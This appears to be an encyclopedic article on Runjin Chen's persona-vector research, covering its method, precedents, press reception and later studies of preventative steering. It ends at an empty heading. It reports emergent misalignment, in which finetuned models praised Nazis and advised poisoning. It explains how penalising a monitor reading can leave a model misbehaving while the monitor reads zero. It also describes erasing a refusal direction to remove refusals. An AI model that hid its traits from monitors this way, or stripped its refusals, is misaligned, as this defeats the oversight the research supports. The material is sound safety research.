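# Persona vectors: the reception and influence of Runjin Chen's research on character traits in language models

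## What are persona vectors, and how much of the idea was new?

A persona vector is a direction in a language model's internal activity that corresponds to a character trait, such as sycophancy (insincere flattery). Researchers find the direction by comparing the model's internal state when it shows the trait and when it does not. They can then use it to measure how strongly the trait is present, or to push the model towards or away from it. The term comes from a paper that Runjin Chen and four co-authors released in the summer of 2025. The AI company Anthropic presented the work to a wider audience in *Persona vectors*, a post on its website dated 1 August 2025. The research concentrates on three traits, labelled evil, sycophancy and hallucination (invented information), with smaller experiments on politeness, apathy, humour and optimism.

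Chen did the work in the Anthropic Fellows Program, which supports outside researchers, while a doctoral student in electrical and computer engineering at the University of Texas at Austin. According to Chen's personal page, Chen has two degrees from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and started at Austin in August 2023, with Zhangyang Wang as adviser. Most of the earlier papers listed there are about graphs and databases, but two from 2019 try to explain what happens inside neural networks. The co-authors are Andy Arditi, Henry Sleight, Owain Evans and Jack Lindsey. *Toward Steering LLM Personality*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the group's affiliations as Anthropic, UT Austin, UC Berkeley and the safety organisations Constellation and Truthful AI. The paper depends on earlier research connected to Arditi and Evans. Arditi had led a 2024 study of how chat models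 refuse requests, and researchers at Truthful AI, which Evans founded, had found that training a model on one narrow flaw can make its behaviour worse in general.

### From a description to a vector

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for the token, called an activation. In the models that Chen's group used, each list has several thousand numbers. The running activation that each layer reads from and adds to is called the residual stream. An activation is also a point in a space with one dimension for each number, and a direction in that space is a way for all the numbers to change together. The method assumes that at least some character traits correspond to such directions.

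The user supplies only the name of a trait and a short description. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) describe the remaining steps in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*. A strong language model writes five pairs of opposed system prompts (standing instructions that come before a conversation), one asking for the trait and the other for its opposite. It also writes a scoring guide and forty questions whose answers could reveal the trait. Half the questions are for extracting the vector and half for testing it. The model under study then answers each extraction question ten times under each prompt, which makes 1,000 answers under the trait prompts and 1,000 under the opposite ones.

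A judge model gives each answer a trait expression score from 0 to 100. The method keeps answers from the trait prompts only if they show the trait, and answers from the opposite prompts only if they do not. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), which reuses the prompts of Chen and colleagues, sets the cut-off at 50 and also discards answers scoring below 50 for coherence. *Persona Matters* (2026) uses the same cut-off and credits it to Chen and colleagues.

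The filter is needed because models do not always adopt the trait they are asked to show. Kocielnik and colleagues built a simplified variant without it for a "risk-seeking" trait, and their average included answers that only objected that an AI has no personal experiences. Their variant also used a fixed set of questions written for general personality tests. Several of these asked about planning and deadlines, so the risk-seeking answers were disorganised as well as bold. Kocielnik and colleagues attribute this to their own shortcuts, and the original pipeline would have written questions to suit the trait. Still, their result shows that a persona vector captures whatever differs between two sets of answers, which can include anything that regularly accompanies the trait.

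The last step is a subtraction. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, print it in this form:

$$v_{t,\ell} = \frac{1}{|D_t^+|}\sum_{x \in D_t^+} h_\ell(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_t^-|}\sum_{x \in D_t^-} h_\ell(x)$$

Here *t* is the trait and ℓ is the layer. D⁺ is the set of answers that show the trait, D⁻ is the set of answers that do not, and h(x) is the residual-stream activation averaged over all the tokens of answer *x*. The persona vector is the average of h(x) over D⁺ minus its average over D⁻, calculated separately for each layer.

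Suppose, using invented numbers, that activations had only two entries, that two evil answers averaged (3, 4) and (5, 6), and that two harmless answers averaged (0, 2) and (2, 0). The evil mean is (4, 5), the harmless mean is (1, 1), and the persona vector is the difference, (3, 4), which has length 5. Projecting a new activation, (2, 6), onto this vector means multiplying the matching entries, adding the products and dividing by the vector's length, which gives (2 × 3 + 6 × 4) / 5 = 6. The evil mean has a projection of 6.4 and the harmless mean one of 1.4, so the new activation is close to the evil mean along this direction. Steering uses the same vector. Subtracting half of it from (2, 6) gives (0.5, 4), which has a projection of 3.5.

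Chen and colleagues ran the procedure on two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from Alibaba and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from Meta. To test whether the vectors caused the traits, they added each one back into the model while it answered ordinary questions. With the evil vector the model began to talk about unethical acts, with the sycophancy vector it fawned on the user, and with the hallucination vector it made things up. The procedure only works on a model that will produce examples of the bad trait. When Zeng and colleagues tried it on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the model refused every prompt that mentioned "evil", so they had no examples of the trait to use.

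Once a vector exists, monitoring the trait takes little more than projecting the model's activations onto it. The researchers wrote system prompts that ranged from discouraging a trait to encouraging it, paired them with different questions, and measured the projection just before the model began its answer. High readings correlated with answers that showed the trait. Anthropic's post suggests that developers could use these readings to watch for drift over a long conversation, and that users might like to know when the sycophancy reading is high. The experiment it describes is an easier case because the prompts explicitly encouraged or discouraged the trait. The same method may or may not detect a gradual change that nobody asked for.

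### What earlier steering work had already done

Almost every part of the persona vector method had a precedent. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) made a steering vector from a single pair of prompts. They ran "Love" and "Hate" through a model, subtracted one activation from the other, and added a multiple of the result to the model's activations on other text. The model then completed "I hate you because" with a declaration of affection. A vector for weddings, added at the best layer, raised the share of GPT-2-XL's completions that mentioned weddings from about 2% to more than 90%. Their technique required no training, only a choice of layer and strength. But a vector made from one pair of prompts is noisy, and the technique did not work consistently across behaviours.

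Two months later, *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) gave the field one of its names and used directions for measurement as well as control. Zou and colleagues collected activations from contrasting prompts, found the main direction along which the differences varied, and used its dot product with new activations to score concepts such as honesty at each layer and token. This produced a working lie detector for a chat model, and persona vectors are monitored in a closely related way. Under the standard of evidence they set, which still applies, a reading that predicts behaviour shows only a correlation, and establishing a cause requires intervening on the activations.

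The closest earlier method is contrastive activation addition, which Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues introduced in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023). Later papers cite it as Rimsky et al., after Panickssery's former surname. The method uses hundreds of multiple-choice questions instead of one pair of prompts. Each question has two versions that differ only in the final answer letter, and the method averages the difference in activation at that letter. Sycophancy and hallucination were among the seven behaviours tested, so two of Chen's three main traits already had vectors in 2023. The evaluation methods were also in place by then. GPT-4 rated free-form answers, and the researchers used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, to check that steering had not damaged the model.

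The results were uneven. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, adding the hallucination vector raised the average probability of a hallucinated answer from 0.54 to 0.78, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.42. Adding the sycophancy vector did not increase sycophancy on multiple-choice questions (0.63 before, 0.60 after), although sycophancy did shift in free-form answers.

Refusal was on the same list. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues argued that a single direction controls whether a chat model refuses a request, across many models. Erasing it stops the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones. This is one of the clearest known cases of a disposition that behaves like one direction, and it made the search for others look reasonable. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, also from 2024, notes a weakness in the usual method. Adding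 a fixed multiple of a vector ignores how much of the behaviour a given context already contains, so the same addition can have different effects on different prompts. Persona vectors are added in the same way and have the same weakness.

The difference of means, steering and monitoring all came from earlier work, and Chen and colleagues present their results on monitoring and control at deployment as agreeing with that work. They claim three contributions as their own: an automatic method for turning a description into a vector, the use of vectors during finetuning, and the prediction of a trait from training data.

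The automation was only partly new. Panickssery and colleagues had already used GPT-4 to write their questions on hallucination and refusal, but they took the rest from existing collections and kept to a format with lettered answers. Chen and colleagues joined the stages into one pipeline and extracted the vector from whole free-form answers. Adding a trait now requires a one-sentence description and some computing time instead of a dataset. The other two claims concern training and respond to a discovery made only months before.

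### Emergent misalignment

Finetuning is the further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset. In February 2025 Jan Betley, Evans and colleagues reported that it can have unexpected harmful effects. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* recounts that they finetuned GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, on 6,000 requests for code with answers that contained security holes. Nothing in the data marked the code as faulty. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also praised the Nazis, said that AIs should rule the world, and advised a user who was tired of their husband to bake him muffins with antifreeze.

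The model gave answers of this kind 20% of the time on a selected group of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger group, while GPT-4o that hadn't been trained on the insecure code almost never did. The team called the effect emergent misalignment. In June, researchers at Imperial College London got such answers about 40% of the time by training models on small datasets of bad medical advice, risky financial advice or tips on extreme sports.

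Two groups offered explanations that same month for what had changed inside the model. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many separate features, and compared the features before and after finetuning. They called one of the features that had grown a "toxic persona". According to *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), it is active on quotations from morally dubious characters in the original training text, and turning it up strengthens the misalignment while turning it down suppresses it.

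Other work supports the finding. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for persona features in four open-weight models. By steering one feature at a time, they produced misaligned answers at rates of up to 62% in aligned models and brought misaligned models back close to normal.

Soligo and colleagues found a direction in activation space for misaligned behaviour. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a philosophical paper on persona vectors, sums up the results of steering with such directions: adding them induces misalignment, subtracting them suppresses it, and the effect is concentrated in a narrow band of middle layers.

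By the time Chen's paper appeared, two other groups had published the idea that a "bad character" inside the model has a direction, and that finetuning moves the model along it. Wang and colleagues found their direction by comparing a model with a version damaged by finetuning. Chen's method instead extracts a persona vector from the ordinary model, before any finetuning, for a trait named in advance. The vector can therefore be used as a warning, but only for traits somebody thought to name.

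### Shifts in finetuning and the screening of data

To test this, Chen and colleagues built datasets meant to give a model bad traits. Some contain nothing that looks evil. One consists of wrong answers to problems from GSM8K, a standard set of school mathematics problems, and a model trained on it went on to give evil, sycophantic and hallucinated answers to unrelated questions. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) starts from this observation. Across the datasets, how far finetuning moved a model along a persona vector correlated strongly with how much the model's expression of that trait changed.

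*Where is the Mind?* offers a simple explanation for why a vector derived from system prompts might be related to finetuning. Finetuning can act on a model much as if it had added a constant vector to the residual stream. If that constant is a multiple of a persona vector, then finetuning and steering are the same operation. This would also explain why the damage spreads, since a constant shift is present whatever the question. But the argument holds only if finetuning produces a constant shift along a persona vector, and a given dataset may not do that.

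Chen and colleagues tried two remedies. The first, subtracting the vector while the finetuned model answers, reversed the change in character but reduced some of the model's general ability. The second, preventative steering, adds the vector of the unwanted trait during finetuning and removes it afterwards. It had a partial precedent in earlier proposals to intervene on activations during finetuning, which Chen and colleagues credit. Zou and colleagues had also trained small add-on modules to reproduce the effect of a steering vector, so that a wanted trait became part of the model. Preventative steering has the opposite purpose, since it supplies an unwanted trait so that the model does not learn it.

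Prediction from data has the least ancestry in the steering papers. The measure is the projection difference, which Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, write as follows:

$$\text{projection difference} = v^{\top}\left[a(x, y) - a(x, y')\right]$$

In this formula, *x* is a prompt in the training set, *y* is the training answer, *y′* is the answer the model would have given before finetuning, and *a* is the activation for each answer. If the invented vector from above is scaled to length one, and the training answer has the activation (2, 6) and the model's own answer (1, 1), the projections are 6 and 1.4 and the difference is 4.6. If the prompt had asked for a villain's speech and the model's own answer already had a projection of 5.5, the difference would be 0.5, and the example would teach the model little that it does not already do.

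On datasets designed to give a model bad traits, the average projection difference predicted well which traits would appear after finetuning. A harder test used LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations between people and language models. For each trait, the researchers finetuned a model separately on the samples with the highest projection difference, those with the lowest, and a random set. The high samples produced more of the trait than the random ones, and the low samples usually produced less. This ordering held even after another language model had removed every sample that openly displayed the trait. That matters in practice because a developer would run an ordinary filter anyway and wants to know what it misses. The missed samples included requests for romantic or sexual roleplay, which raised the sycophancy reading, and answers to vague questions, which encouraged hallucination.

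Kowal and colleagues explain why such a simple quantity should work and where it may not. An older tool, the influence function, estimates how a model's behaviour would change if one training example counted for slightly more. The full calculation needs gradients, which measure how the model's error responds to small changes, and a huge matrix for the curvature of that error. Replacing both this matrix and a second one, which links the training prompt to the test prompt, with the identity matrix reduces the calculation to the dot product of the trait vector with the gradient at one layer. The difference between the two answers' activations then approximates the gradient. Each substitution saves time but loses some accuracy.

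Their experiments support this. They finetuned the same two models that Chen's group had used on datasets that were half harmless and half harmful, ranked the examples by each method, removed the worst and trained again. Scoring 1,000 examples took 142 seconds with projection difference and 1,161 with influence functions. On bad medical advice and extreme opinions, where the training data resemble the evil answers they lead to, the projection methods reduced evil more than influence functions did. The projection methods were less reliable on the mathematical mistakes. This is a problem because a human reader would see no danger in wrong sums that lead to evil answers. Anthropic presents the method as a way to flag both whole datasets and individual training samples, and here it became less reliable at sorting individual samples.

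On ordinary data, it worked very well to rank training answers by a plain projection, without comparing them to the model's own answers. Kowal and colleagues trained a base model, Qwen2-7B, on conversations written by volunteers for the OpenAssistant project. Training on all the data raised the model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score with an evil score of 0.8, so the subtraction in Chen's measure was not needed in this case.

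Researchers can also screen data without the automated pipeline. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), a study of where sycophancy enters a model, used contrastive activation addition to make its vector from an existing set of sycophancy questions, and confirmed that the vector could both increase and decrease sycophancy. The study then projected the datasets from every stage of training onto the vector to see which activated that direction most.

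## How did Anthropic, the press and researchers respond in August 2025?

Anthropic's post of 1 August 2025 presented persona vectors as a response to chatbots whose character changes without warning. It opened with two cases that had made the news. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted an alter ego, Sydney, that declared love for users and threatened them with blackmail. More recently, xAI's chatbot Grok had briefly called itself MechaHitler and made antisemitic comments. Anthropic then described less dramatic changes, such as models starting to flatter users or invent facts, and admitted that shaping its own models' character was "more of an art than a science".

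The two opening cases, Sydney and MechaHitler, involve other companies' products, and Chen and colleagues studied neither. They worked on two small open models, both named in the post, and in most experiments they deliberately induced the bad traits with prompts or purpose-built finetuning data. It is unknown whether a persona vector would have given warning of either case.

In its post, Anthropic defines persona vectors as patterns of activity that "control" a model's character traits. The steering experiments support this if "control" means only that changing the vector changes the trait. Anthropic's own results count against a stronger reading, that developers can set a trait as they like without affecting anything else. Subtracting the vector while the model answers, called inference-time steering, made the model "less intelligent", which Anthropic called unsurprising because the researchers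 were tampering with its brain. In its conclusion, Anthropic more modestly claims only "some handle" on where these personalities come from and how to control them.

The authors also posted a summary on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. It leaves out Sydney and MechaHitler, which appear in Anthropic's post, covers monitoring in one sentence because earlier work had already done it, and adds a list of open questions. The authors did not know why a vector taken from text that already shows a trait should also predict the effects of finetuning. They suspected that a persona lasts for many tokens, so a model that has just shown a trait will probably show it again soon. They also asked how many dimensions persona space has, and whether some traits are hard to reach with methods that look for a single direction.

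### The brain and the vaccine

Anthropic explained the research with two comparisons that the press then repeated. One loosely likens persona vectors to parts of the brain that "light up" when a person is in a certain mood. This works reasonably well for monitoring, because a high projection onto the vector goes with a trait much as brain activity goes with a mood. But it is misleading about location, because a persona vector involves all the numbers in an activation and does not pick out a separate part of the network.

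The vaccine comparison refers to preventative steering, in which researchers add the vector of an unwanted trait during finetuning. Anthropic wrote that a dose of "evil" makes a model more resilient to evil training data, because the model no longer has to change its own personality to fit the data. The invented numbers from earlier show how this could work. Harmless answers average (1, 1), evil answers average (4, 5), and the persona vector is the difference, (3, 4). Finetuning on evil answers pushes a harmless model from (1, 1) towards (4, 5) by changing its weights, the stored numbers that determine its activations. If researchers add (3, 4) during finetuning, the activation is already at (4, 5), so the training data no longer pushes the weights to change. When they remove the vector, the activation returns to (1, 1).

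Unlike a vaccine, which helps the body resist later infections, preventative steering relieves the pressure on the model only during one round of finetuning. Nothing in the method as Anthropic describes it would protect the model if somebody later finetuned it on evil data without the vector. Co-author Jack Lindsey also used the vaccine comparison in an interview with The Verge, but he added a description that fits better. He said that the data peer-pressures the model into a bad personality, and that the researchers give it that personality "for free" and take it away at deployment.

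### Press coverage

The Verge, VentureBeat, The Decoder and PC Gamer all covered the work, but only The Verge interviewed anyone involved. Hayden Field's article there, *Anthropic studied what gives an AI system its 'personality'*, opened with what changes a system's personality and what makes it "evil". Field spoke to Lindsey, whom Anthropic had chosen to lead a new "AI psychiatry" team. Lindsey described a model that was trained on wrong answers to maths questions and then named Adolf Hitler as its favourite historical figure. Lindsey said the model looks for the kind of character who would give wrong answers, settles on an evil one and adopts it. This is a hypothesis about emergent misalignment, and none of the experiments in the article tests it.

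Field did not mention that the tests used two small models or that steering them at inference time reduced their abilities, so a reader could easily assume the results were about Anthropic's own products. The article also took the brain comparison further than Anthropic had, describing parts of the network that correspond to traits and a "sycophancy area" that activates on certain data.

VentureBeat's *New persona vectors from Anthropic let you decode and direct an LLM's personality* was written for companies that build on language models. It opened with a toolkit for developers and focused mainly on screening training data. A company that finetunes an open model on outside data, including text generated by other models, could give the model hidden traits, and persona vectors offer a way to check the data first. VentureBeat named both test models and noted that subtracting a vector can harm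 performance. But it wrongly located the vectors in the model's weights; they are directions among its activations. It also reported that Anthropic had suggested it would use the technique to improve future versions of its own model, Claude. Neither the sentence it quoted in support nor the rest of Anthropic's post mentions such a plan.

The Decoder's *Persona vectors allow Anthropic to steer language model behaviors like sycophancy and evil* followed Anthropic's account most closely and included both the test models and the loss of ability. It was the only one of the four to mention Anthropic's earlier research on features, in which artificially activating a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge made a model respond as if it were the bridge.

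PC Gamer's *Deliberately giving AI 'a dose of evil' may make it less evil overall* joked that its own headline could turn up on a torn newspaper after the robot apocalypse. The writer counted 181 uses of "evil" in the 60-page paper, admitted to not having read all of it, and relied on Anthropic's post for the rest. The article did report that steering after training made the model less intelligent. It ended by complaining that using the method seems to mean conceding that AI will tend towards evil whatever anyone does, and that developers can only build up its tolerance. The vaccine comparison suggests this reading, but the experiments don't support it, because the models turned evil after finetuning on data that the researchers had designed to have that effect.

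None of the four outlets named Chen or quoted an outside researcher. Anthropic's post does not name Chen either. It credits participants in the Fellows program as a group, so a reporter would have had to open the paper to find the authors' names. DeepLearning.AI's later summary, *Toward Steering LLM Personality*, lists Chen first.

### Is "evil" a character trait?

In an aside, Field told readers that AI has no personality or character traits, that a language model is a pattern matcher, and that researchers use words such as "sycophantic" and "evil" to make their work easier to follow. But in the quotations around this caveat, Lindsey talks about a model that thinks, interprets data and gives in to peer pressure. To calculate a persona vector, researchers need two sets of answers that a judge model can tell apart, but they don't need to assume that the model has an inner life.

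Emmett Shear, OpenAI's interim chief executive in 2023, objected to the label "evil". Shear argued that evil is not a personality trait, that large-scale evil usually comes from deluded people who are sure they are doing good, and that the researchers had really found a "Cartoon Villain". The writer Zvi Mowshowitz quoted the objection in a weekly newsletter, *AI #129* (2025). Mowshowitz agreed that most evil is unintentional but did not think that Anthropic had misunderstood this. The researchers define evil as actively seeking to harm, manipulate and cause suffering, which Mowshowitz considered a good description of something to steer away from. Mowshowitz proposed "anti-normativity" as a possible better name and warned developers not to suppress everything that a cartoon would present as villainous.

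The evil vector comes from answers a model gives when prompted to be evil, so it captures the model's performance of an evil character. This supports part of Shear's case. Suppressing that performance is still worthwhile, given that finetuned models have praised Hitler. But a model with a low reading on the evil vector could still do serious harm by acting on a mistaken idea of what is good.

### Hopes and worries about side effects

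Mowshowitz was otherwise enthusiastic. People already work hard on prompts that give a chatbot the right manner, and persona vectors might let them adjust that manner directly. Mowshowitz wanted a sycophancy checker that users could switch on and, better still, a way to turn the sycophancy down. Mowshowitz complained in the newsletter that Anthropic's post left out monitoring and steering during use, although the post covers both. In the long run Mowshowitz expected all these techniques to fail, because a sufficiently intelligent system would not let a personality get in its way.

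Others suspected that preventative steering would do damage of its own. Vetch, a Hacker News user, thought it naive to expect an added vector to improve behaviour without unwanted effects elsewhere, and predicted that a future paper would find some. A LessWrong reader asked the authors whether they had tried the method on ordinary data, where there is no bad trait to block and the added vector might only be a hindrance.

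The authors replied in the comments under the LessWrong version of Anthropic's post with a preliminary result. They had finetuned a model on correct answers to medical questions while adding the evil vector, at a strength that fully prevented the evil trait when finetuning on wrong answers. The model scored 72.3 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 72.4 before finetuning and 68.8 after finetuning without the vector. Its rate of medical mistakes fell from 12% to 4%, the same improvement as without the vector. The result is reassuring, but it covers one trait and one dataset, and the authors did not explain why the model finetuned with the vector kept more of its general knowledge.

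### The "most forbidden technique"

The main technical objection was that preventative steering breaks a rule many safety researchers take seriously, against training an AI using interpretability techniques, the methods for reading what goes on inside it. Mowshowitz (2025) had named the rule that March in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, but the idea is older. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* quotes a 2022 version from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, who argued that training against a detector of bad thoughts produces partly better thoughts and partly bad thoughts that are harder to detect.

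Training reduces a loss, a number that measures how badly the model's answers fit the training data. Suppose a developer adds a penalty to the loss whenever the projection onto the evil vector is high. Training can lower the penalty by making the model less evil, or by changing the direction that represents the trait while the model stays evil. For example, an activation of (4, −3) has a projection of zero onto the invented vector (3, 4). If the later layers learn to produce evil answers from such activations, the monitor reads zero even though the behaviour has not changed.

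On Hacker News, ctoth asked why preventative steering was not a case of this. Mowshowitz shared this concern and, in *AI #129*, found steering during training more worrying than steering during use, because a model in use does not change in response to the steering, while a model in training might learn to behave badly without setting off the detector.

A user called ec109685 answered ctoth by pointing to the details of the method. The researchers calculate the vector beforehand and keep it frozen, and they add no term to the loss that depends on the projection. The difference is easy to see in symbols:

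$$\text{penalty:}\quad \min_\theta \; L(h_\theta) + \lambda\,\frac{v^{\top}h_\theta}{\lVert v\rVert} \qquad\qquad \text{preventative steering:}\quad \min_\theta \; L(h_\theta + \alpha v)$$

θ stands for the model's weights, *h* for its activation, *L* for the ordinary loss and *v* for the persona vector. λ sets the strength of the penalty, and α sets the strength of the steering. Only the first expression includes the projection. According to ec109685, the authors also tried a penalty on the projection, and it did hide the signal elsewhere, as the objection predicts.

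The usual form of the objection doesn't apply to preventative steering, which never rewards a model for a low reading. Training therefore doesn't directly push the trait into a form the vector can't detect. Mowshowitz's description of a model learning to evade a detector fits the penalty much better.

A narrower version of the worry remains. As ec109685 noted, adding the vector at one layer did not always remove the trait, although adding it at every layer worked better. When part of the trait gets through, the model has learned it despite the added vector, possibly in directions the vector does not cover, and a monitor using the same vector could miss it. Another user in the thread, drewbeck, imagined a model that scores low for sycophancy but still flatters people, in which case researchers would need to calculate a new vector. The best evidence against this is that Chen's team also had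 a judge model rate the answers themselves, and those ratings stayed close to their original level.

Freezing the vector also does little for researchers who want to keep interpretability as a held-out test, meaning one that plays no part in training. A developer who trains with the evil vector and then checks the finished model with the same vector no longer has an independent test. The same concern came up in the discussion of a later Alignment Forum post, *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training*. Its author, who has worked on such methods, replied that it was not yet clear that interpretability is good enough to serve as a test, since no existing lie detector for models can be trusted.

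The same author worried more about detectors that developers retrain repeatedly during training than about frozen ones. If a model is trained against a frozen detector, researchers can probably build a new one that works, but repeated retraining may leave nothing in the model for any detector to read. The author also expected these techniques to work best when they influence what a model generalises from its data. Training tends to find the easiest way to fit the data, so if a model can fit it without the bad trait, the intervention only has to make learning the trait harder than the alternative. Preventative steering seems to work this way, because a model can learn to get sums wrong without becoming evil.

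Alex Turner, whose group had steered GPT-2-XL with pairs of prompts in 2023, joined the Hacker News thread as Turn_Trout. Turner wrote that nobody had empirically validated the "most forbidden" label, that the worry might or might not be correct, and that researchers should run experiments. The persona vectors paper's trial of a penalty, as ec109685 reports it, is some evidence that the worry is justified, but one trial cannot show how general the effect is. Researchers could test the worry directly for preventative steering by extracting a new vector from the finished model and checking whether it detects any of the trait that the old one misses.

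## Does adding a bad trait during training keep a model from learning it?

Preventative steering changes one step of finetuning. At one layer, or at every layer, researchers add a fixed multiple of the persona vector to the model's activation for each token:

$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$$

Here *h* is the ordinary activation, *v* is the vector of the unwanted trait, and the coefficient α sets the strength. Anthropic explains that the vector already supplies the change that training on the data would otherwise produce, so the model is under less pressure to make that change itself. If this were the whole explanation, a steered model would finish training with about as much of the trait as it had at the start and would learn everything else in the data normally, but neither prediction has held up exactly.

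### New facts and harmless data

In September 2025 Chen and Andy Arditi published *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, which tested whether teaching a model true facts makes it hallucinate more. A true fact that is new to a model resembles an invented one, because either way the model has to state something its earlier training doesn't support. Finetuning might teach the model only the facts, or it might also make it more likely to assert things in general.

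Chen and Arditi used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write 1,000 facts about events after December 2023, each rephrased as 20 short conversations, and finetuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on them. Qwen's accuracy on the facts rose from about 6%, achievable by plausible guessing, to 93%. They then increased each kind of steering until the hallucination score returned to its original level of about 20 out of 100. Inference-time steering needed a coefficient of 2.0, and accuracy on the new facts fell to 37%. Preventative steering needed 1.25 and left accuracy at 79%. It also preserved the MMLU score, which inference-time steering reduced considerably.

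Preventative steering was clearly the better of the two, but with it the model lost about one in seven of the facts it would otherwise have known. MMLU could not measure this loss because it tests older knowledge.

The post also extends the preliminary test on harmless data that the authors described in August. This time they steered at every layer, tried a range of strengths, and used both correct medical answers and answers the model had written itself. MMLU scores hardly changed. The evil score stayed near zero, and the sycophancy and hallucination scores, which started higher, dropped almost to zero.

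Relief from pressure can't explain that drop, because training a model on its own answers doesn't pressure it to change. The cause may be that training compensates for the added vector, which the invented numbers from earlier can illustrate. A harmless model has an activation of (1, 1), and adding the vector (3, 4) moves it to (4, 5). The activation that fits harmless data is still (1, 1), so training changes the weights until they produce (−2, −3), which becomes (1, 1) when the vector is added. Once the researchers remove the vector, the activation is (−2, −3), and its projection is −3.6, compared with 1.4 before training. Real training need not go that far, but it pushes in that direction.

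### Comparisons with other defences

Companies that let customers finetune their models need a defence that stops emergent misalignment without ruining the model's performance on the customer's task. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026) compared five possible defences in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*. They finetuned Qwen2.5-7B on subtly harmful answers about code, law, medicine and security, then asked it general questions. Without a defence, it gave misaligned answers 4% to 26% of the time, depending on the dataset. Preventative steering with the evil vector cut these rates by 96.6% on average, and the answers also became more coherent.

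The steered model also learned less of the narrow task. Its rate of harmful legal answers fell from 22.7% to 3.9%, and its rate of harmful medical answers fell from 51.7% to 29.7%. Kaczér and colleagues consider this a drawback because it shows that the method can keep a model from learning what is in the customer's data. They did not find this problem on harmless tasks. The steered model learned arithmetic with swapped operators about as well as an unsteered one, and it did better on reading questions in Faroese (48.8% against 41.6%). Penalizing the model for drifting from the original model's outputs also prevented most misalignment, but it stopped the model from learning the swapped operators at all.

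The results above all come from supervised finetuning, in which the model learns to reproduce answers in a dataset. Preventative steering failed in reinforcement learning, where the model writes its own answers and training rewards the good ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning on school mathematics raised the accuracy of a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, from 66.3% to 90.7%. With the evil vector added during training, final accuracy was 66.0% at a coefficient of 1 and 38.3% at a coefficient of 5. Results varied widely among the three runs at each setting. In the run that Kaczér and colleagues plot, the reward collapsed during training. A likely reason is that a model steered with the vector seldom produces a correct answer, so training has little to reward.

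Kaczér and colleagues rate their own defence best overall. It leaves the activations alone and instead mixes a small amount of harmless data into the finetuning set. They choose examples to which a misaligned model assigns much lower probability than an aligned one does, and they leave out refusals. Adding 5% of such data cut misalignment by 94.3% on average while still letting the model learn the narrow task, and a related version without the selection step also worked in reinforcement learning. The ranking is less clear for preventing misalignment alone. On the larger Qwen2.5-32B, the selected data left misaligned answers at 4.0% after legal training and 7.9% after medical training, compared with 0.6% and 0.4% for preventative steering. These scores come from single runs.

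Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, point out a weakness in experiments of this kind: if misalignment is the only thing a model could generalise, a method that stops all generalisation will look good. They therefore trained models on data with one wanted and one unwanted trait, both of which spread to new questions. In one case, the data was reckless advice about extreme sports translated into French, and the model was supposed to pick up the French but not the misalignment. Across nine such set-ups, preventative steering and inoculation prompting, which asks for the bad trait in the prompt, gave the best trade-offs among existing methods.

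Riché and colleagues' method did somewhat better on average, but the margins of error were wide. It replaces the vector with an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained only on the bad trait. They attach the adapter during finetuning and then discard it. An adapter can supply behaviour that is hard to evoke in other ways. In three set-ups where prompts could not draw out the unwanted trait, adapters worked in all three and preventative steering worked in two.

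### Side effects on refusal

MMLU measures knowledge, so a steady score doesn't show that a model is as safe as before. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) repeated the procedure on three models and tested whether they still refused harmful requests. MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 points as the steering strength changed, but refusal rates often changed much more.

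The largest changes came with the hallucination vector. On Qwen2.5-7B, the attack success rate on HarmBench, the share of its harmful requests that a model fulfils, fell from 72.3% without steering to 4.4% at the highest strength. The hallucination score was still 77.3 at that strength, so the vector affected refusal more than the trait it was supposed to block.

This result is less encouraging than it first appears because the starting figure of 72.3% was itself a product of the finetuning. After training on the sycophancy data instead, the same model had an attack success rate of 20%. The hallucination data seem to have weakened the model's refusals, and steering may have mostly counteracted that damage. On another test, XSTest, the model recovered less and still complied with roughly a quarter or more of the unsafe requests.

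With the sycophancy vector, the changes were smaller and inconsistent. On Llama-3.1-8B, attack success on HarmBench rose from 8.2% to 11.9%, while compliance on XSTest fell slightly. On Qwen2.5-14B, attack success on HarmBench did not change, and compliance on XSTest rose from 42% to 59%. Tang and colleagues trained each model once per setting and give no margins of error, so the Llama result could be noise. The shift with the hallucination vector is less likely to be noise because it appeared in all three models.

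Tang and colleagues also steered at a single layer, whereas Chen and Arditi's follow-up steered at every layer. That may be why hallucination stayed so high in Tang and colleagues' tests. At a coefficient of 1.25, it was still above 96, compared with about 20 in the follow-up when steering at every layer. However, the follow-up trained on true facts, while Tang and colleagues trained on answers chosen to cause hallucination, and the same coefficient may not steer equally strongly when the number of layers differs. Because Tang and colleagues steered at only one layer, their results can't show how much refusal would change under Chen and Arditi's version of the method.

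### Why the trait stays out

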